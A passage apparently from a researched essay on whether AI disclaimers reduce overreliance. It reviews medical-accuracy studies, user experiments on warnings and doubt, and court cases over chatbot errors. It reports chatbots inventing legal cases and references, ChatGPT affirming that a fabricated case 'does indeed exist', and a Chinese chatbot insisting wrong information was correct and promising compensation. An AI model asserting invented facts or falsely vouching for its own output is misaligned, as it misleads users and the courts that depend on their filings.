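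This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it provides little evidence of how often chatbots fail with ordinary questions. CIDRAP's headline, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, could easily mislead readers about that rate. Grok had the highest rate of poor answers in the test, at 58%, and ChatGPT's was 52%, according to ScienceAlert. The chatbots refused to answer only two of the questions, so they rarely handled doubtful premises that way.

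Draelos and colleagues used more typical questions in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). Physicians reviewed 888 answers to questions about general medicine, women's health and children's health. The share they judged problematic ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama, and the share they judged unsafe ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o.

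Studies from 2026 have found unsafe answers at broadly similar rates. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, reviewers judged 28 of 300 answers about nerve pain from diabetes unsafe or potentially unsafe (9.3%). ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at 5%, and ByteDance's Doubao the highest, at 15%. Only six of the 28 were major problems. Comparing these results with the 2025 study can't show whether chatbots have improved, because the two studies used different questions and definitions of "unsafe".

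Chatbots can also fail to give the referrals that are supposed to make disclaimers unnecessary. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared chatbots' advice on straightening teeth with expert consensus. Reviewers found safety concerns in 15% of ChatGPT's answers, 20% of Claude's, 42.5% of Microsoft Copilot's and 62.5% of Gemini's. In 38 of the 56 answers with safety concerns, the chatbot failed to send the patient for an examination or further tests that they needed. This may be compatible with the finding that models refer nearly everyone, because a chatbot can mention a dentist and still steer a patient towards a treatment before anyone has looked at their teeth. Models may also treat orthodontics as less risky than chest pain, and so refer fewer patients.

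Some errors occur because users leave out information, as Pataranutaporn warned. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* looked at four dangerous conditions among patients with low back pain. When patients' details came from a structured questionnaire, the number of safety-risk cases fell from 48 to 16 for ChatGPT 5.1 and from 38 to 28 for DeepSeek V3.2. Chatbots might therefore prevent more harm by asking the right follow-up questions than by adding a warning.

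Other errors call for a specific caveat. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18.2% and 50.0% of its references, depending on the set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is less misleading, though less impressive. The caveat "Check that this article exists" would be useful to a patient who wanted to show a cited article to a doctor.

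Clinicians don't catch every mistake either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* studied a tool for clinicians in African primary care. Almost all of its responses agreed with local guidelines, but 115, or 7.8%, contained potentially harmful recommendations. Evaluators thought clinicians had followed 25 of these fully and 42 partly. Patients, who know less medicine, will probably catch fewer mistakes.

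These results don't support the claim that errors are now rare enough for users to do without caveats. But the disclaimer "I am not a doctor" would have done little to help with most of the errors, because it wouldn't have told users which part of the answer was wrong. Two of the 2026 studies used ChatGPT 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which may well make fewer mistakes.

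Nobody outside the companies can measure how much harm the remaining mistakes do. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and the user has no way to report it. Menczer also acknowledges benefits, including plain explanations at any hour and better access for people who face language barriers. A full account would weigh those benefits against the errors, which the accuracy studies don't do.

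### What the companies say about health use

OpenAI encourages people to use ChatGPT for health. It announced a dedicated health feature in January 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), and opened it to adults across the United States in July. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that ChatGPT can help them understand their information and have "more informed, personalized conversations" (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

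OpenAI says the service is not for diagnosis or treatment and can't replace a doctor, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT навчився працювати з медичними даними, але функція доступна не всім* (2026). The launch coincided with a lawsuit by a Florida man who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him.

The feature and the disclaimer are difficult to combine in practice. Weinstock, a magazine columnist, opened her blood test results on a weekend, when her doctor was unavailable, and asked ChatGPT why her ferritin and vitamin B12 were above the normal range. Anyone in that position wants to know what the results mean for them, which is very close to asking for a diagnosis. Advice to consult a doctor is little help until the doctor is available, but knowing which symptoms would make the result urgent is useful immediately. Access to medical records should improve such advice by giving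 the model more of the facts that patients forget to mention. It also makes the answer look more like a doctor's, which increases the risk of overreliance.

OpenAI's binding rules offer these users little protection. The ban on automating high-stakes medical actions without human review is aimed mainly at businesses that build on its models. When a person reads an answer about their own blood test and decides to wait, nobody else reviews that decision. OpenAI says in the introduction to the same policies that it publishes "what our systems can and can't do", but a patient would need to know how often ChatGPT misreads test results, and for which tests.

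Google promises that AI Overviews "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". That is a better standard than a disclaimer on every answer, because it requires the system to recognise when expert advice is important. It is also harder to meet, and outsiders can't check it without knowing how often the summaries leave out that advice when it is needed. Google also gave no error rate when the Guardian questioned the accuracy of some health summaries in January 2026. It replied that the "vast majority" were factual and helpful and that their accuracy was on a par with other search features, as Search Engine Journal reports.

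Anthropic's models behave much like OpenAI's in Flathers and colleagues' results. Claude Fable 5 referred 99% of people who described their own condition to a professional, and its answers almost never included a disclaimer that it wasn't qualified to advise them. It recommended another professional in only 43% of answers to clinicians, compared with 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even a low error rate matters because so many people use these tools. If 1% of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each day received an unsafe answer, that would be 400,000 people. Many would ignore the answer or come to no harm, and some would have had worse information without it. A company with access to those conversations could estimate how many people acted on a bad answer, and whether the advice to see a doctor stopped others from doing so.

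## Experiments on whether warnings change what users do

Researchers without access to real conversations can run experiments in which they decide which answers are wrong and record who accepts them. Several experiments have found that a warning makes people accept fewer wrong answers. Warnings improve people's overall accuracy much less often, because they can also lead people to reject good advice.

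### How researchers measure reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling. For example, a programmer who doubts a model's code but installs it anyway, and so introduces a security hole, has overrelied on the model.

In one common design, a participant answers a question alone, sees the model's advice and then answers again. If the first answer matches the advice, the researchers set that case aside, because they can't tell whether the advice had any influence. For the remaining cases, they calculate how often participants switched to the model's answer when the advice was good and how often they switched when it was bad.

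A harmful warning can look successful if researchers count only the wrong answers that people accept. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a user working alone gets half of any set of questions right. A user who follows every answer gets 80 right. If a blanket warning makes the user follow only 70% of the model's answers, right and wrong alike, accepted errors fall from 20 to 14, but the user also accepts only 56 of the 80 right answers. The user answers the other 30 questions alone and gets 15 right, for a total of 71, nine fewer than without the warning.

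With a better-targeted warning, the user might accept 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The user then answers the other 16 questions alone and gets 8 right, for a total of 84 right answers.

Rejecting an answer helps only if the user's own answer is more likely to be right, so blanket warnings do more harm as models improve. With a model that is right on 95 of 100 questions, the same blanket warning would reduce the number of right answers from 95 to about 82. This count treats all mistakes as equally bad, and a pharmacist might give up several right answers to avoid accepting one lethal one. But people also make dangerous mistakes without a model's help. Under the blanket warning in the first example, 15 of the user's 29 mistakes come from the user's own answers.

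### General disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing disclaimer against two more elaborate warnings. They recruited 400 people online in the United States. Each person worked on two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. Bo and colleagues prepared the advice in advance, and it was right about half the time on the logic questions.

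A control group saw the advice unaltered. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer at the end that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw a version that highlighted the words that the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw advice that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out themselves.

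The table gives the results for the logic questions. The last column is the rate for good advice divided by the rate for bad advice, so a value of 1 would mean people followed both equally often.

| Version of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
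| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Suppose people disagreed with a model 100 times, the model was right in 80 of those cases, and they followed advice at the rates in the table. Compared with unaltered advice, highlighting would make them reject about 11 more right answers and only about 4 more wrong ones. The true loss of right answers could be smaller, because the fall in good advice followed was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

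The plain disclaimer did better than either alternative, and only its ratio differed significantly from the control group's. It also added almost no time, whereas the implied answers nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice about the jars.

This result could easily have occurred by chance, however. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with the control group's 12 times, counting three different definitions of reliance for the jars, and only this comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars or change how many logic questions people got right after the advice. Across all groups, accuracy on those questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had given the right answer whenever they or the model had it.

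The experiment also differed from ordinary use in ways that could push the result in either direction. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources, so people who read "Remember to verify this information" could only reconsider their answers. But participants also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice and earned a bonus for correct answers, so they may have thought much more about the question than someone who goes straight to a chatbot.

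The evidence that a vaguer notice works is weaker. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to make diagnoses. Some saw the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and others saw no warning. The notice made no significant difference to how they used the advice. Unlike Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, it doesn't tell the reader to do anything, and many of the students had probably seen it before.

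### Answers that express doubt

A developer can also put the warning in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but").

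People who saw answers with no expression of doubt got 63.9% of the questions right. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal wording raised it to 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. People with no AI got 74.2% right, so even the first-person wording only brought users back to roughly the accuracy they would have had without the AI.

The harm came from the four questions that the AI answered wrongly. On those, people who saw plain answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. People without AI reported searching the web for 92.9% of the questions, while people who saw plain answers reported doing so for only 19.1%. First-person doubt restored only a small part of this searching. People in that group searched for 34.1% of the questions where the answer expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others.

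This experiment favoured any warning that reduced reliance, because people working alone were much more accurate than the search engine. With a more accurate system, the same wording could do harm. In the first-person group, an expression of doubt raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right. If the system had been right on 80% of questions, those changes would have reduced correct answers by slightly under one per 100. Impersonal doubt would have reduced them by about six per 100. These estimates are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis, and Kim and colleagues had used preset quality rules to exclude 38% of the responses they collected.

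They also inserted the doubt at random, so it didn't help users identify wrong answers. A model that expressed doubt mainly about its wrong answers could produce something like the 84 correct answers in the earlier example. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues that gives this some support. When the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence in the answers came closer to the model's actual accuracy.

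The phrase a model uses to express its confidence has a large effect on whether people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a trivia task in which people could accept a model's answer or look it up themselves. It reports that nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while the reliance rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

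*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time on average. It combined this rate with how often models are confidently wrong, and estimated a nearly 10% chance that someone would rely on a confident wrong answer from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the most accurate model tested, though newer models have since overtaken it.

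### Explanations and sources

An answer should, in principle, be easier to check when it comes with reasoning and references. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and a fictional model called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, chosen because most people in a pilot had got them wrong. Theta was right on half of them. It gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

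Participants didn't answer on their own first, so the researchers measured reliance by how often the final answer agreed with Theta's. The table gives these rates and the share of questions people got right in the experiment. The last column gives the share calculated for a model that was right 80% of the time, assuming people behaved the same way.

| Form of the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct in the experiment | Correct with an 80% model |
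|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, which is what a good warning should do. But sources alone gave the best overall results only because Theta was so unreliable. On these figures, once a model is right more than about 57% of the time, people do better with both sources and an explanation.

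Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71.4% of people who saw only the answer wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28.2% of those who also saw an explanation.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, while 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. This difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. People who clicked still gave Theta's wrong answer more than 60% of the time. The links in the experiment were all real and relevant, unlike many of the references that ChatGPT-5.2 gave in the rosacea study.

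Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but listed the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

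### Telling users where a model fails

In theory, a warning about a specific limitation should help people reject more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short warnings of this kind on 225 people, who identified satellite images, birds or fake hotel reviews. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group saw the suggestions and also a message, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", whenever an item was of a type that the AI handled badly.

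The AI's suggestions were prepared in advance, and most of the errors were in two types of item per task. For birds, these were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 that carried a message.

On the review and bird tasks, people who saw the messages did better than people working alone. They did no better on the satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right. They did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than people who saw the AI's suggestions without messages, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

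The messages helped most with the woodpeckers. People could usually tell the two species apart on their own, but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's suggestions, and the messages eliminated that drop in accuracy. With the fake reviews, the messages made no significant difference on the items they described. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to do once they knew the AI was probably wrong. Yet a review could only be real or fake, so anyone who read that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of its answer. Participants evidently needed to be told to do this, as well as being told about the limitation.

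Specific messages may have another advantage over a blanket warning, because a user who knows where an AI fails has more reason to follow it elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues argue that this explains part of the improvement, but the evidence is tentative. On the ordinary bird items, for example, people who saw the messages were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's suggestions.

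Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied the same idea with language models. They note that people who see a model write poems and answer intricate questions understandably assume that it can do simple arithmetic. Teaching people a model's failure patterns helped them anticipate when it was likely to be wrong, but did not measurably improve the accuracy of people and model working together. The researchers therefore recommend measuring how well people anticipate a model's errors. This is a sensible test of whether people have understood a limitation, but patients and clinics also need better decisions. The researchers also found that automated methods for discovering failures need to improve.

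### Stated trust and actual checking

A warning might make people doubt an answer but not check it, or check it but miss the error. Blanchard and colleagues separate these possibilities and criticize researchers for rarely doing so. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and only two examined doubt.

They conclude that people rely less on wrong answers when something makes checking easier, such as a link or a visible contradiction. They also consider descriptions of specific failures promising, but they overstate Cabrera and colleagues' findings by reporting improvements in all three tasks. They rate general warnings as the weakest type, based on only a few studies, and Bo and colleagues' results on logic questions are a partial exception.

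General warnings about AI can reduce trust without changing what people believe. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, described by Blanchard and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had written. In Cabrera and colleagues' woodpecker task, by contrast, messages changed people's answers but not how much they said they trusted the AI.

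People's reports of how often they check answers are also unreliable. In the medical search experiment, participants said they had used the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of their answers, but they had clicked on a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title agreed with it.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what 77 people did on screen while they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model whose responses contained planted errors. Those who let more errors into their work tended to skip the task instructions and paste whole sections. Some hesitated over an answer, as a disclaimer is supposed to make users do, but they asked the same model a follow-up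 question and then accepted the false information anyway.

More worryingly, Todkar (2026) claims in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can increase confidence, because readers take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty. The evidence for this is weak. In the study, 52 people read short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI and rated them on five-point scales. They made no decisions, so the study couldn't measure reliance. Todkar doesn't report whether people trusted the paragraphs more with a disclaimer than without one, which would test the claim directly. Todkar relies instead on written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

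The ratings are hard to interpret. People who saw no disclaimer were still asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and their average answer was 3.12 out of 5. The version rated most influential, which used bold type, averaged 3.40, and the differences between versions were not significant.

Larger experiments give little support to the claim. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated advice with a disclaimer as less helpful than unaltered advice. In the medical search experiment, expressions of doubt didn't significantly change how trustworthy people thought the system was, and first-person doubt made them less willing to use it. A few participants, though, thought the system was expressing doubt to seem thoughtful or protect its credibility. Some people may therefore react as Todkar describes, but nobody has shown that this effect outweighs the caution a disclaimer produces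 in others.

### Warning fatigue

Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, while a regular chatbot user may see the same line thousands of times. People learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, an effect known as alarm fatigue, and Bo and colleagues caution that the benefit of their disclaimer might not last. They expect disclaimers to work best for new and occasional users.

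When every answer carries a warning, users have more reason to ignore the warnings as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 warnings appear on correct answers. A user who stops reading them will usually lose nothing, but will miss the warning when an answer is wrong. Regular users may therefore have lost less than newcomers when chatbots dropped their medical disclaimers.

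These experiments can't show how quickly fatigue sets in, because each lasted one session. In Todkar's study, paragraphs about AI scored 3.11 for influence with a warning at the top and 3.12 with no warning. Todkar sees signs of fatigue in these ratings, but a difference of 0.01 can't show that people had stopped noticing warnings. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people who saw messages became more accurate with each item, by about 0.6 percentage points for the reviews and 0.3 for the birds. The messages appeared on only a third of the items, and the AI was wrong on most of those, so people had good reason to keep reading them.

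Bo and colleagues suggest varying a disclaimer's wording within the conversation, or showing it only where errors are especially common. Varied wording might hold people's attention for longer, but the disclaimer would still accompany mostly right answers, which is why people tire of it. Showing it only where errors are especially common addresses that cause, but requires the developer to know where the model fails.

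### Checking in everyday use

People probably check sources less often when nobody is watching. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources 63.8% of the time. In the online experiment with Theta, where no researcher was listening, participants did so 25.8% of the time. The tasks also differed, so observation may explain only part of the gap.

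Evidence from real use is scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 incidents from a public database of AI failures between 2015 and 2025. The number of incidents in which people relied on AI without adequate checking rose as AI spread. The count doesn't measure how often people fail to check, because the database contains only reported incidents, and errors caught in time are unlikely to be reported.

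Anthropic has better data on ordinary use because it can study conversations with its own models. According to The Decoder, the company analysed nearly 10,000 anonymised conversations with Claude. Claude produced an artifact (a finished product such as a document, code or an interactive tool) in 12.3% of them. Users gave more precise instructions in these conversations but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

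A polished document may make answers seem complete and reduce people's wish to ask more, as Theta's explanations did. But Anthropic didn't assign artifacts at random, and people who ask for code differ from people who ask for advice. Users may also check the output elsewhere, as Anthropic acknowledges in *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*. A programmer can run the code, and a manager can send the document to a colleague, but neither check would appear in the conversation. Running the code will reveal a crash but is much less likely to reveal a security hole, and a programmer who doesn't know that the model tends to write insecure code has little reason to look for one.

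## Court cases over errors that users had been warned about

When relying on an AI model's wrong answer causes harm, a court may have to decide whether the user, the deployer or the developer should pay. Courts have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, regardless of any warnings that came with the software, and a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake even though the correct information was one click away. General warnings have helped two developers win, one in the US and one in China, but in both cases the person suing had not shown any actual loss.

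### Invented citations in court filings

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyers answered with a brief citing earlier court decisions that supported his case, but ChatGPT had invented at least six of them.

According to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research for Mata's brief, asked ChatGPT to argue Mata's side and then to provide cases. Two weeks after the brief was filed, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases it cited. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find several either, and ordered copies. Mata's lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written, including one whose legal analysis Castel called "gibberish". They did not admit where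 the cases came from until late May, almost three months after filing the brief.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as an author. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyers had broken Rule 11, a federal rule under which anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal arguments. This duty long predates ChatGPT and applies whether or not a tool carries a warning.

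The tool's own warning therefore makes little difference to a lawyer's position, because the lawyer should check the output with or without one. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes competence, supervision and candour as duties that lawyers can't delegate. Using a trusted brand doesn't excuse a lawyer either. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool sold to law firms. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court's view that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools.

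Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. It listed 690 decisions in mid-December 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

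The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the total very high.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin often finds cases late. The total includes 944 cases from before 2026, about 250 more than the database contained in mid-December 2025. Courts decided some of the additional cases in the last two weeks of the year, but Charlotin probably found most of them months after they were decided, so the counts for recent quarters are likely to grow too.

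Of the 1,492 US cases that Vaquill counted in the database in October 2026, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. The cases concerning lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contains invented citations, because the database can't include errors that went unnoticed.

### Why lawyers still don't check

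Schwartz testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". When he couldn't find one of the cases, *Varghese*, he supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. Castel did not believe that Schwartz still thought this in May, after both Avianca and the court had searched without success. But if his account is true of even the first few days, a notice that output may be inaccurate would have done little to correct him, because search engines also return inaccurate material. A warning that ChatGPT invents whole cases, complete with judges and docket numbers, would have been more likely to do so.

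At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist". Asking the same model again adds almost no independent evidence, even though it feels like checking.

Few lawyers can now say they didn't know that AI models make such errors. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed made-up quotations attributed to real cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When someone pointed out the error, the lawyer deleted the quotation marks but did not correct the filing's false statements about those cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Scientific American reports that a lawyer in Alabama, told that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised that it would not happen again and then cited more "at the end of the very next sentence",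 as one justice put it.

These lawyers had received a specific warning and presumably understood it. They may have failed to act on it partly because a proper check takes a lot of work. Someone with the right database can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but confirming that it supports the argument means reading it, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save. Even the quick check was awkward for Schwartz, whose firm's research service had limited access to federal cases.

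Lawyers can more easily skip checking citations when they share the work on a brief. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery in Oregon, three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), one of the clients may have helped generate them, and the court found that the lawyers had not tried to verify the citations with a conventional tool. A lawyer who receives a finished draft from a client or colleague never sees the chatbot's warning and may not know that one was used.

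The penalties are often modest too. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the 158 US entries that involved lawyers and had a significant dollar figure, although *Couvrette* cost more than $110,000. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour would lose $3,000 by spending seven and a half unpaid hours on checking. Embarrassment probably deters lawyers more than the money does. Judges have also tied penalties to how lawyers respond once someone spots the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeal court imposed $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. This encourages lawyers to admit mistakes but does little to make them check beforehand.

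### Air Canada's chatbot

Ordinary customers have no professional duty to check a model's output, so it is harder for a deployer to blame them. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused a refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

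Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

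Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, but Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

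The decision mentions no warning on the chatbot, only a link, so Rivers did not have to decide what effect a warning would have had, and companies can't conclude from the case that warnings are useless. If the answer had included the sentence "Check the refund rules on this page before you book, because the chatbot may get them wrong", Moffatt would have found it much harder to show that relying on the answer was reasonable. A standing notice that chatbots make mistakes would probably have helped the airline less, since customers would still have had no reason to doubt that particular answer.

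Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers held that it had not proved this defence. A company that supplied its terms might have had more success. Rulings from a small-claims tribunal don't bind other courts, but this one has greatly influenced discussion. Two years later, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still presented it as the decision that made companies' exposure clear.

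CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes a case in which a Chinese court reached a different result in December 2025. A Mr Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot generated replies stating that the information was correct and that he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggesting that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

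The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. It held that the promise of compensation did not express the company's intention and that Liang could not reasonably have relied on it. It also found that the company had met its duty of care, partly because it had displayed notices about AI-generated content on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently in the interface.

The two rulings come from different legal systems but are easy to reconcile. Moffatt lost money by believing an airline about its own refund rules, which the airline was in the best position to know. Liang asked a general chatbot about a campus that the chatbot's company didn't run, and the court stressed that he had suffered no harm. The chatbot's promise of compensation is closer to Moffatt's case, since it concerned what the company would pay, but it was far less believable than a 90-day refund window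 on an airline's website.

### Disclaimers and defamation

The company that Liang sued had developed the model and also ran the service. OpenAI was in a similar position when the radio host Mark Walters sued it in Georgia. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that, after several unsuccessful attempts, ChatGPT generated a false allegation that Walters had been involved in embezzlement.

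In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons, according to the law blogger Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT could invent things and had seen "repeated disclaimers". Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

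The first reason could have troubling consequences. OpenAI's disclaimers were addressed to Riehl, but Walters, whose reputation was at stake, could not act on a warning shown to someone else. Goldman observes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, "this litigation genre is moot". The court's reasoning was narrower, however. Riehl also knew that the lawsuit was too recent for the version of ChatGPT he was using, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The result could be different if a less experienced reader believed an accusation and passed it on.

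The court also rejected Walters's claim that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT while knowing that it would hallucinate. The court said that publishers aren't negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. OpenAI's openness about hallucination therefore helped its defence and did not count as an admission of fault.

### Failure to warn and Character.AI

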